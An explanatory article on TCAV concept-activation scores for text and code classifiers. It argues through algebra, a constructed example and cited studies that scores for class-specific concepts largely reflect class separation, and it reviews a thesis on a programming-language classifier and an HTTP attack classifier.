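# Do concept scores for text and code classifiers measure concepts or class separation?

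## How concept scores are computed for text and code classifiers

In interpretability research, concept-based methods estimate how much a named idea, such as "striped", "negative emotion" or "function declaration", influences a classifier's output. Older methods mark the pixels or words that mattered for a single prediction, whereas a concept method usually gives one number for a whole class of inputs. The best-known concept method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017, though later work usually cites the 2018 conference version). They tested it only on images and left other kinds of data to future work.

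A TCAV score lies between 0 and 1. A high score can mean that the classifier relies on the concept, or that most of the concept's examples came from one class, so the method found the direction separating that class from the rest. To tell these apart, readers need to know what goes into the computation and what the score measures.

### From a text to a vector

A text classifier takes a text and returns one number, a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A sentiment classifier may have two classes, positive and negative, while a programming language classifier has one for each language.

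Many text classifiers begin as general language models. Developers first train a network such as BERT to predict hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it by adding a small classification layer and continuing training on labelled examples, which adjusts the network's weights to the new task. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses BERT models that others had fine-tuned in this way to classify film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. A code classifier can have the same design, with source code in place of prose.

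BERT, a transformer, splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in code, also brackets and operators), and turns each token into a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "good" can reflect the "not" in front of it. BERT also adds a classification token, called CLS, to the start of every text. Eggen and colleagues explain that this token's vector summarizes the sequence and that the classification layer computes the prediction from it.

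TCAV works at a chosen layer, which splits the network into two parts. The lower part, $h$, turns an input $x$ into its activation $h(x)$, the vector of $d$ numbers that the layer produces. The upper part, $g_k$, turns that activation into the logit of class $k$.

### The TCAV procedure

The analyst first collects a concept set, a group of inputs that show the concept, and a negative set for contrast, often drawn at random. For "function declaration", the concept set could hold code snippets that declare a function, and the negative set could hold arbitrary snippets. The examples need not come from the classifier's training data, and the concept need not be one of its labels. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures from an image search engine.

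The analyst runs both sets through the lower part of the network and fits a linear classifier to the resulting activations. This second, much smaller classifier learns a flat boundary in activation space that separates concept examples from negative ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C$, is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, and that logistic regression is the common alternative.

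Next comes the concept sensitivity. For an input $x$ of class $k$, the analyst asks how fast the logit of $k$ changes when the activation of $x$ moves a very small distance along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v_C) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k$ lists how the logit responds to each of the $d$ numbers in the activation, and its dot product with the CAV gives the response along the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs, $X_k$, for which this sensitivity is positive:

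$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In a toy example with two-dimensional activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and four Python files have the gradients (2, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2) for the class "Python". The sensitivities are 0.4, 1.4, −0.2 and 0.22. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. If the second sensitivity were 140 instead of 1.4, the score would still be 0.75, because only the sign matters. Kim and colleagues note this and say that one could instead use a measure that accounts for magnitude.

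A score of 1 means that a small step along the CAV raises the class's logit for every input in the class, and a score of 0 means that it does so for none. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. This is right about the direction of the effect, but the score would also be 0.5 if the step strongly raised the logit for half the inputs and strongly lowered it for the other half.

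The choice of layer limits the possible scores. If only a linear layer lies between the activation and the logits, the gradient is the same weight vector for every input. All inputs then have the same sensitivity, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. A value such as 0.7 can arise only as an average over several CAVs.

### The test against random examples

Any two sets of inputs will produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new random negative set. They run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores, with a mean of 0.5 as the null hypothesis, and divide the significance threshold by two as a Bonferroni correction. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, they treat the concept as significantly related to the class. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the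 test, so they removed it.

Every run uses the same concept set, so the runs differ only in their negatives. In the version that Wenkmann and Garreau formalise, the analyst divides a pool of $R$ random examples into $s$ groups of $R/s$ each, trains one CAV per group and reports the mean score. Scores can vary between runs, and Wenkmann and Garreau describe practitioners who might obtain 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

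A common variant measures the baseline that Kim and colleagues assume. Google's People + AI Research group uses it in the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), a program for inspecting models. According to the group's *Components and Features*, LIT trains 15 CAVs that contrast the concept set with random examples and 15 more that contrast random examples with other random examples. It then compares the two groups of scores with a t-test and withholds the concept's score if the p-value is above 0.05.

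The analyst can also replace the random negatives with examples of a second concept, which gives a relative CAV. For "striped", the negatives could be dotted and meshed textures together. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments because related concepts tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions, and contrasting them directly allows finer distinctions. LIT also offers relative CAVs, but when the two sets are small, it tries several subset sizes and returns one that reaches significance, which biases the reported p-value downward.

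### What changes when the inputs are texts

A linear classifier needs inputs of a fixed size. Image classifiers usually receive pictures of one size, so every activation has the same number of entries. Texts and source files vary in length, and a transformer layer produces one vector per token, so the analyst has to reduce these vectors to one. The method used affects what the CAV can represent.

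One solution is to give every text the same number of tokens, by cutting long texts and filling short ones with a padding token, and then join all the layer's numbers into one vector. This vector keeps word order, but the same word in third and in fifth place fills different entries, so the linear classifier has to learn the concept separately for each position. Cutting also loses whatever comes late in the text, which in a source file could be most of the function declarations.

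Reading only the CLS token avoids the problems with padding and position. This is a natural choice just below the classification layer, because the prediction depends on that vector alone. It is less complete in a middle layer, where the other tokens still pass information upwards through attention. A gradient taken at the CLS token misses the part of their influence that has not yet reached it.

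Averaging the token vectors also gives one fixed-size vector, but the network's upper layers usually take the separate token vectors as input, so there is no gradient with respect to the average. The analyst can instead move every token's vector by the same small step along the CAV. The sensitivity is then the dot product of each token's gradient with $v_C$, summed over tokens.

Eggen and colleagues use a related scheme. They train a logistic regression on the vectors of all tokens, compute one sensitivity per token, weight it by the attention that the CLS token pays to that token, and average:

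$$S_{C,k}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, [\nabla g_k(h(x))]_i \cdot v_C$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $a_i$ is the attention weight, averaged over the layer's attention heads. They tested this version only on an image transformer, whose tokens are image patches. The sensitivities varied widely between patches in early layers and became more uniform in deep ones. They hypothesize that attention spreads information about the concept to patches that do not show it. If the same holds for text, a deep layer's vector for a harmless word may contain some information about an insult elsewhere in the sentence.

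Concept sets also differ between images and text. A photograph of striped cloth shows a texture fairly directly, but a text concept can be a word list, a group of sentences or a slice of an existing dataset. A bare word list isolates the vocabulary but presents it in a form absent from the classifier's training data. Sentences from a dataset are natural inputs for the classifier, but they also carry a topic, style, length and label. Two widely available tutorials use concept sets from opposite ends of this range.

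### Two set-ups: Captum and LIT

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, has a tutorial on using TCAV with a sentiment classifier. The classifier is a small convolutional network trained on IMDb film reviews. Its filters slide over the text in windows of three, four or five words. Every text has seven tokens. The concept is "positive adjectives", and its examples are strings of mostly full stops that contain a phrase such as "so good" or "love it". The tutorial varies the phrase's position so that the concept does not depend on it. The negative examples are five sets of word sequences drawn at random from a collection of poems.

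The tutorial computes CAVs in the layers with four-word and five-word windows. Each layer has 100 filters, and a seven-token text has four window positions in the first layer and three in the second. Captum flattens each layer's output into one vector, which gives 400 and 300 numbers per text. It then takes the dot product of each input's gradient with the CAV and returns the share of products that are positive.

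The concept scores high for three positive sentences, including "A terrific film so far !", against all five neutral sets and in both layers. It scores low for three negative sentences. But a score computed from three sentences can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The tutorial's t-test compares the concept's five scores with the five scores of the neutral sets. In the sample classifier and results on Captum's reference page, *Concept-based Interpretability*, two contrasted concepts have exactly opposite CAVs, and their scores add up to 1 (0.58 and 0.42, for example). When this is the case, the neutral scores add no information, so the t-test amounts to testing the concept's scores against 0.5 while counting each run twice.

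Captum also returns a score meant to reflect magnitude. The reference page defines it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, but the source code computes the average sensitivity. Anyone who reports the magnitude score should check which formula their version uses.

PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV* demonstrates concept scores in LIT on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The user searches the dataset for "acting", "actor" or "actress" and saves the 28 matching sentences as a slice, which becomes the concept set. The negative set is a random sample of the rest of the dataset, and the activation used is that of the CLS token. The concept's score for the class "positive sentiment" is about 0.91. PAIR expects the reference point to be near 0.5 for a well-calibrated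 classifier. A slice of sentences containing "music" gives no significant result.

PAIR concludes that the acting concept has a strong positive effect on the prediction, and tells users that a longer bar means a greater influence. But the score counts signs, so a longer bar means that the effect has the same direction for more of the sentences. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. PAIR recommends at least 15 examples per concept and warns that if every sentence that mentions music were full of praise, the slice would capture praise as well as music.

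### Other ways to find a direction

Some researchers skip the linear classifier and subtract one average from another. The difference-of-means CAV is $v_C = \mu_C - \mu_N$, where $\mu_C$ is the mean activation of the concept set and $\mu_N$ that of the negative set. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the mean of both sets together from $\mu_C$. With $n_C$ concept examples and $n_N$ negatives this comes to

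$$\mu_C - \frac{n_C\mu_C + n_N\mu_N}{n_C + n_N} = \frac{n_N}{n_C + n_N}(\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

which is the same direction at a different length. They measured an average speed-up of 46 times over support vector machines on image networks. A third recipe, the pattern-CAV, regresses the activations on the concept label, and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) contains a proof that it too reduces to the difference of means when the label is simply yes or no. *SwordBench* (2026) confirms the agreement in practice for sets of equal size, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between the three. Schmalwasser and colleagues also show when a trained classifier should agree: both sets must follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction, and the layer must have many more dimensions than there are examples. Real activations rarely have equal spread. The difference of means then gives full weight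 to any average difference between the two sets, whatever its cause.

Other methods find concepts without a concept set. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe one that cuts images of a single class into segments and clusters them, after which a person inspects each cluster to see what it shows. For text classifiers, Eggen and colleagues cite work by Jourdan and others that uses non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates a table of activations, with one row per text, by the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One contains a short list of directions, and the other contains the strength of each direction in each text. A sparse autoencoder does something similar on a larger scale, using a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. In all three cases, a person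 names the concept last, by looking at the examples in which a direction is strongest and deciding what they have in common.

### Decoding, use and meaning

A sentence such as "the classifier uses function declarations to recognise Python" contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first is that the concept can be decoded from the layer, meaning that a linear classifier can tell concept examples from negatives by their activations. The evidence is the classifier's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues used this accuracy to estimate where an image network learns a concept, and found that colours were decodable throughout the network while objects became easier to decode in higher layers. Accuracy on the training examples proves very little, because a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of examples, even random ones, when the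 layer has more dimensions than there are examples.

Good held-out accuracy doesn't establish the second claim, that the network uses the direction. Lee and colleagues stress that the linear classifier is trained separately and may pick up a correlation that the network ignores. For example, sentence length might be predictable from a sentiment model's activations even if it has no effect on the model's prediction. Concept sensitivity is relevant to this claim because it measures how the class's logit changes along the direction. However, it is a derivative, so it describes a very small step from the activations of real inputs, not how the prediction would change if the direction were removed entirely.

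Kim and colleagues tested this second claim in a controlled experiment. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report. This is good evidence that the score can track how much a network uses a concept, although the concept set for "image" consisted of the class's own pictures.

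The third claim is that the direction represents the concept it is named after. No step of the computation checks this, since the name is only the analyst's label for the concept set, recorded in its file name. In the Captum tutorial, the concept strings are mostly full stops and the negatives are mostly words of verse, so a linear classifier could separate them by punctuation alone. The printed sample of "positive adjectives" also includes "grotesque". The low scores for negative sentences are some evidence against the punctuation explanation, but there are only three such sentences.

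Kim and colleagues checked what a CAV represents by sorting pictures by their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes, so the CAV may represent suits and ties more than the job. For text, PAIR likewise recommends sorting the dataset by similarity to the CAV and reading the top sentences.

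## Why separating classes is enough to produce a high score

Suppose an analyst takes PHP function declarations as the concept set and random code in several languages as the negative set. The concept set differs from the negative set in two ways, because all of it declares functions and all of it is PHP. A CAV that points from the negatives to the concept examples picks up both differences. For the difference-of-means CAV, simple algebra can separate the two.

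### Splitting the CAV in two

Let $p(y)$ be the share of the concept set that belongs to class $y$, and $n(y)$ the corresponding share of the negative set. Write $c_y$ for the mean activation of the concept examples in class $y$, and $m_y$ for the mean activation of the negatives in that class. Each set's overall mean is the weighted average of its class means, so the CAV, before scaling to unit length, is

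$$v_C = \sum_y p(y)\,c_y - \sum_y n(y)\,m_y$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\,m_y$ gives

$$v_C = \sum_y p(y)\,(c_y - m_y) + \sum_y \big(p(y) - n(y)\big)\,m_y$$

The first sum compares concept examples with negatives of the same class. It captures the concept within classes, plus any other difference between the two groups there, such as length. The second sum depends only on the class mix of the two sets and on where the classes lie in activation space, and it contains no concept activations. It is zero when the analyst uses class-matched negatives, which have the same class mix as the concept set.

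For a general concept, such as "comment" in any programming language, the analyst can keep the second sum near zero by drawing examples evenly from all classes. This is impossible for a class-specific concept, whose examples all come from one class $k$, as long as the negatives are random. The second sum then becomes

$$\big(1 - n(k)\big)\,(m_k - m_{\text{other}})$$

where $m_{\text{other}}$ is the mean of the negatives from outside class $k$. The difference in the second bracket is the class direction, which separates class $k$ from the rest. Its weight is 1/2 with two equally common classes and 5/6 with six, so the problem grows with the number of classes.

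Just below the output, the effect on the score has an exact form. If only a linear layer lies above the activation, the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds the layer's weights for that class and $b_k$ is a constant. The sensitivity to the unscaled CAV is then

$$w_k \cdot v_C = (\text{mean logit of the concept set}) - (\text{mean logit of the negative set})$$

So the TCAV score is 1 whenever the classifier gives the concept examples a higher average logit for class $k$ than the negatives. Any competent classifier gives PHP function declarations a higher PHP logit than random code because they are PHP. In lower layers the gradient varies between inputs, so a score of 1 isn't guaranteed, but the layers above must still turn PHP-like activations into high PHP logits.

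### A constructed example

In this constructed example, a classifier distinguishes six equally common programming languages, and its activations have two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is +1 for PHP and −1 for every other language. Coordinate 2 is 1 if the snippet declares a function and 0 otherwise, and half the snippets in each language declare one. The PHP logit equals coordinate 1, so the model does not use function declarations.

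The average PHP function declaration has the activation (1, 1). The average random snippet has (−2/3, 1/2), because one snippet in six is PHP and half declare a function. The CAV is the difference, (5/3, 1/2). The concept within PHP contributes (0, 1/2) to the CAV, and the class mix contributes (5/3, 0). The gradient of the PHP logit is (1, 0) for every input, so every sensitivity is positive and the TCAV score is 1.

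If we replace the concept set with a random subset of PHP snippets, we get a placebo concept, whose members have nothing in common beyond their class. Its CAV is (5/3, 0) and its score is also 1. Even PHP snippets *without* function declarations, the opposite of the original concept, score 1, with the CAV (5/3, −1/2).

With class-matched negatives, subtracting PHP snippets without declarations from PHP snippets with them gives (0, 1), and the sensitivity is exactly zero. The score is then 0, because only positive sensitivities count. Real activations vary a little for reasons unrelated to declarations, so the CAV's first coordinate would be a small number of random sign. Each run would score 0 or 1, and the runs would average about 0.5 if the analyst redraws both sets each time. If the concept set stays fixed, its chance deviation pushes every run in the same direction, and the average can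 be far from 0.5.

The table adds two other models. In one, the PHP logit is the sum of the two coordinates, so declarations count as evidence for PHP. In the other, the PHP logit is coordinate 1 minus coordinate 2, so declarations count against PHP. In all three models, every PHP snippet gets a higher PHP logit than any non-PHP snippet.

| Concept set | Negative set | CAV | Score if the model ignores declarations | Score if they count for PHP | Score if they count against PHP |
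|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP with declarations | Random code | (5/3, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random PHP (placebo) | Random code | (5/3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PHP without declarations | Random code | (5/3, −1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PHP with declarations | PHP without declarations | (0, 1) | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the matched design distinguishes the models. The declaration concept would score 1 when compared against random code, even for a model in which declarations count as evidence against PHP, unless the weight on coordinate 2 were below −10/3 times the weight on coordinate 1.

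The size of the sensitivity preserves some information that its sign loses. With CAVs scaled to unit length, the placebo's sensitivity is 1 in all three models. The declaration concept's is about 0.96 in the model that ignores declarations and 1.25 in the model that counts them in favour of PHP. Comparing magnitudes with a placebo therefore helps here, but it misses weak effects, since the concept's sensitivity would still be below the placebo's if the weight on declarations were positive but less than about 0.15 times the weight on language.

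### Why the random test lets this through

The usual significance test changes only the random negatives between runs. In the constructed example, the first coordinate of the CAV is $2(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the share of PHP in that run's negatives. This coordinate is positive unless every negative is PHP. Any run with at least one non-PHP negative therefore scores 1, and the test rejects its null hypothesis of 0.5 as strongly as possible.

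Measuring the baseline, as LIT does, doesn't change the result. The first coordinate of a CAV between two random sets can be positive or negative, depending on which set happens to contain more PHP. These CAVs score about 0.5 on average, while the concept averages 1, so 15 runs of each are enough for a significant difference. Both versions of the test check whether the direction has a consistent effect on the class. The class direction has a very consistent effect, so the placebo passes both as easily as the concept does.

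A more careful null distribution doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a 100% false positive rate for TCAV's t-test and proposes a permutation test, which generates noise vectors by shuffling the labels "concept" and "negative" among the examples. In the PHP case, shuffling gives the two groups the same class mix on average. This removes the class direction from the noise vectors but not from the CAV under test, so the spurious result would still look significant. Shuffling labels only within each language would keep the class direction in both the noise vectors and the CAV.

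### Trained classifiers have the same weakness

Most TCAV users fit a linear classifier, often called a probe, instead of subtracting means. In principle, a probe could avoid the problem because it doesn't need coordinate 1 if coordinate 2 alone separates the two sets. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may still use features it doesn't need.

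They split the activation into concept features and features of the main task, the one the model was built for. They assume the concept features alone perfectly separate the concept examples from the negatives. Their probe maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough.

The argument starts from a clean probe, which uses only concept features. If the main-task features also happen to separate the examples closest to the probe's boundary correctly, tilting the boundary slightly towards those features moves all of these examples further from it. The other examples are far enough away that a small tilt does not reduce the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so training favours it even though its accuracy is no better.

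Suppose the concept set in the constructed example consists of PHP snippets with declarations, at (1, 1), and the negatives are snippets without declarations from other languages, at (−1, 0). Coordinate 2 separates the two sets perfectly, but the maximum-margin direction is proportional to (2, 1), which puts twice as much weight on the language as on the declaration. Adding a single PHP snippet without a declaration, at (1, 0), to the negatives changes the direction to (0, 1). In noise-free data, one well-placed counterexample can therefore fix a maximum-margin probe, whereas a difference of means needs the class shares to match between the concept set and the negatives. Real activations are noisier, and in the experiments the effect of the correlation was gradual.

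Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on three text tasks. In the first, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of a negation word such as "never" or "nothing". The other two tasks use tweets. In one, the model detects mentions of other users, and the concept is the writer's gender. In the other, it classifies sentiment, and the concept is the writer's race. They trained each model only on examples with a single value of the concept, such as sentences without negation words, so it could not learn to rely on the concept.

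They then froze the models and trained probes on datasets with different values of $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the concept label and the task label agree. A value of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the labels always agree. At 0.5, the negation probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose with $\kappa$, although the model had not changed. In a synthetic text dataset where the activations did contain the concept, accuracy was about 94.5% at 0.5 and also rose with $\kappa$. An analyst who saw only the correlated data would have concluded that the contradiction model represents negation, when the probe was mostly detecting contradiction.

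An ablation experiment, which removes a direction and measures how the output changes, shows how much of the main task these probes had learned. The method trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats. A model that doesn't use negation should lose no accuracy. But the contradiction model fell to chance accuracy for every $\kappa$ above 0.5, and the two tweet models fell below 60%. Stopping early caused a different problem. In the synthetic dataset at $\kappa = 0.8$, the model's accuracy first dropped at the 27th iteration. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original model had ignored the concept.

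Kumar and colleagues did not compute TCAV scores, but their ablation result applies directly to CAVs. If the probes' directions had contained no task features, deleting them could not have destroyed performance on the task. Before each deletion, the probes for the three real datasets were trained for only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate. Their chance-level accuracy at $\kappa = 0.5$ may therefore understate what the activations contained, but the limited training doesn't explain why accuracy rose with the correlation.

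They also propose a measure for checking a probe before using it as a CAV. Analysts divide the probe's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails by the accuracy of a probe trained within a single class, and the measure is how far this ratio is from 1. For a "function declaration" probe trained mostly on PHP, these examples would be PHP snippets without declarations and declarations in other languages. A probe that had learned to recognise PHP rather than declarations would get them wrong.

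### The same error in later work

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues later found the same pattern in TCAV scores for images (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024). They generated pictures of simple shapes with different colours and textures, then trained one network on pictures in which all combinations were equally likely and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores in the first network, but red also had a high score in the second. Because every red example was now a triangle, the CAV for red pointed partly towards triangles. The second network misclassified none of the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, and the researchers conclude that it was unlikely to be using red. This result shows that the network did not need red, though red might still have raised the logit as extra evidence of a triangle.

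Nicolson and colleagues tried two kinds of negatives in their experiment with skin lesions, and did not consider the scores from either meaningful. With random images as negatives, probes for several medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy was 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were now often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because opposites shared a negative set. In the algebra above, the same mean is subtracted to compute both CAVs, so both contain whatever distinguishes lesions with vascular structures from lesions without them.

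In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested a skin-cancer network on a concept it could not have learned. They inserted a microscope lens into images after training and varied its correlation with melanoma in the analysis data from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens should have had no importance, but the linear probe's score for it rose with the correlation, reaching up to 12% of the total across all concepts. Two CAV-based scores stayed high and fluctuated. They compare the error to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the effect of a relevant variable that was left out is credited to a correlated one.

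The paper's own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains when the other concepts and the class label are also available to explain it. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. ICON accounts for class membership statistically instead of through the choice of examples, as matching does. It assigns shared variation to whichever variable contributes most, which reduces false positives but could also cause it to miss a concept that the model does use if the concept overlaps heavily with the class.

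A better CAV estimator does not remove the confound. *Navigating Neural Space* describes a toy experiment in which each activation is the sum of a concept signal and a distractor, which can include the signals of other concepts. Logistic regression deviates from the true concept direction, but the difference of means recovers it because the distractor is random with respect to the concept and averages out. For a class-specific concept, the class signal is a distractor present in every concept example but only some of the negatives, so averaging does not remove it.

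The warning about probe accuracy still appears in research on language models. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang's 2019 argument that a probe may learn the task itself or exploit surface features.

### Is only the name wrong?

A defender of TCAV could accept all of this and reply that the computation is correct. The score describes a direction, and moving along (5/3, 1/2) does raise the PHP logit, so any mistake lies in calling that direction "function declaration". Nicolson and colleagues also attribute the problem to the name. One could even defend the name, since a PHP function declaration is by definition PHP, so a direction towards PHP is part of the concept.

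The defender is right about the mathematics, but under this defence we learn little from the score. If the accurate name for the CAV is "PHP", a score of 1 means that the PHP logit rises as activations become more like those of PHP code, which the classifier's accuracy already showed. People who ask about function declarations usually want to know whether the declaration matters once the language is fixed, but the score against random code is the same whether or not it does.

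The name also affects how people read the result. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that users of supervised probes are prone to confirmation bias and may be too confident that a probe has captured the intended concept. Sorting inputs by their similarity to the CAV can strengthen that confidence. In the constructed example, PHP snippets with declarations have the largest dot product with the unscaled CAV, about 2.17, so the top of the list seems to confirm the name. But PHP snippets without declarations come next at 1.67, far ahead of function declarations in other languages at −1.17, so the ranking depends more on the language than on whether a snippet contains a declaration.

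### Where matching stops working

Class-matched negatives remove the class term from the CAV, but they only work if activations vary within the class. The layers near a classifier's output separate classes and may keep little other information. If PHP snippets with and without declarations have almost the same activations there, the difference between them is mostly sampling noise. Scaling the CAV to unit length hides this, because a CAV made of noise is then as long as any other. Held-out accuracy close to 50% is a warning sign of this problem.

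A matched score near 0.5 in such a layer may mean that the classifier never used declarations, or that its lower layers used them as evidence for PHP and passed on only the class information. An analyst can try to distinguish these cases by repeating the matched comparison in earlier layers, where a probe can still separate the two groups.

The evidence shows this loss only for concepts that the model did not use. Rane and colleagues trained one skin-cancer network on images without the microscope lens. Its early layers encoded the lens, but the encoding faded starting four layers before the output. In another network, trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, the lens kept a large share all the way to the prediction. The chance-level negation probe of Kumar and colleagues on uncorrelated data fits the same pattern, since retaining negation would not have helped that model either.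 Neither experiment shows a model discarding a concept after using it, so it is still unknown how often this happens in text and code classifiers.

Matching is also impossible when every example of the class contains the concept. Nearly all PHP files begin with the same opening tag, so hardly any unedited PHP files can serve as negatives. To separate such a concept from the class, the analyst has to edit files instead of selecting existing ones.

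## A programming-language classifier and an HTTP attack classifier

In the master's thesis *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Politecnico di Torino, 2025), Marmello looked for shortcuts, which are patterns that give a model high accuracy on its training data but fail in real use. Marmello computed TCAV scores for the concept "PHP function declaration" in a real classifier of programming languages, and the scores for the class PHP were close to 1 in every layer. The thesis also covers a classifier of attacks in web traffic and compares TCAV with three other explanation methods. Marmello concluded that TCAV does not suit language models.

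### The two classifiers

The code classifier is Hugging Face's *CodeBERTa-language-id*, which labels a snippet as Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python or Ruby with an accuracy above 0.999. It consists of CodeBERTa, a six-layer model trained to predict hidden tokens in code, and a small classification network on top. The published training script freezes CodeBERTa and trains only the classification network. If the released model came from this script, the six layers were never trained to classify languages, and they represent a snippet's language only because this helped CodeBERTa predict hidden tokens.

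The second classifier has twelve layers. It reads an IP address followed by an HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a web server, and assigns one of 21 labels, most of them types of attack. One label is directory traversal, in which the attacker uses patterns such as "../" to reach files outside the folder the server is supposed to share. The model was trained on 601,518 requests from a private dataset. Marmello describes its accuracy as high in training and poor in testing, but gives no figures.

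Marmello had three chatbots write a small test set of 258 requests, checked the labels by hand, and found that the classifier put 96% of the requests into only five classes. Some of the classifier's errors may come from the test set. The thesis's breakdown of the training data lists no examples of adware, ransomware or spyware, but 47 of the test requests have these labels. Some labels also overlap, since "injection" can include code execution.

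### Concept sets and negatives

For the code classifier, Marmello defined two general concepts, "comment" and "function declaration", with examples from all six languages. Each class-specific concept, such as "PHP function declaration", used only the function declaration examples from one language. Each CAV used 300 concept examples. The concepts for the attack classifier had only about 50 examples each. IP addresses, HTTP methods and host names served as general concepts, and "path traversal" was specific to the directory traversal class.

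The thesis doesn't say where the negative examples came from, but the code inputs came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of whole functions from GitHub. If the negatives came from there too, nearly all of them also contained a function declaration. The PHP declarations would then differ from the negatives in language and length, since a declaration is one line and a function usually has many, but not in whether they declare a function. PHP makes up 28% of the CodeSearchNet test data, so the class direction would enter a difference-of-means CAV with a weight of 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

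Marmello tried three strategies for turning texts of different lengths into vectors of equal length:

- **Truncated** cuts every text to the length of the longest concept example.
- **Padded** fills every text up to the model's maximum length. Concept examples are short, so most of their vector represents padding.
- **Average** takes the mean of the token vectors.

With 768 numbers per token and a maximum of 512 tokens, the limit in Hugging Face's script, each padded vector has 393,216 entries. That is far more than the few hundred examples, so only held-out accuracy would show whether the linear classifier learned anything. The thesis doesn't report it. If the negatives were whole functions, the classifier could tell the two sets apart by the amount of padding alone.

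### What the scores were

Marmello trained CAVs in every layer and repeated each test 30 times. Under the padded strategy, "PHP function declaration" scored high for PHP in every layer and run. Scores for the other class-specific code concepts also approached 1 for their own language, and the average strategy gave the same pattern.

Marmello's thesis offers two explanations for these scores but does not decide between them. Either the concept is meaningful and the model represents it well for that class, or the CAV has only learned to distinguish the class from all others. The second explanation requires no further assumptions about the model, because a class-specific concept set and mixed negatives are enough to produce high scores in an accurate classifier.

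Scores for the general concept "function declaration" did not favor any language. This would be expected if the class-specific scores came mainly from the class, but also if the model uses declarations as evidence for whichever language they are written in.

"Comment" leaned towards Python, but only under the truncated and padded strategies. The mix of classes in the concept set doesn't obviously explain this. The table, calculated from the thesis's counts, compares each language's share of the two general concept sets with its share of CodeSearchNet.

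| Language | Comments | Function declarations | CodeSearchNet test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21% | 21% | 22% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 17% | 6% |
| Ruby | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| Java | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| Go | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| PHP | 11% | 21% | 28% |

If the negatives followed the last column, the comment CAV's positive examples would have a larger share of JavaScript and Ruby than the negatives, and almost the same share of Python. The lean could still come from class. Python and Ruby both mark comments with "#", so an isolated Ruby comment may look like Python to the classifier. Comparing the average Python logit of the comments with that of the negatives would show whether this happens. Marmello calls it speculative to say that the model associates comments with Python.

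In the attack classifier, general and class-specific concepts behaved alike. The "path traversal" concept had no clear influence on the directory traversal class, even though the concept's examples show that attack.

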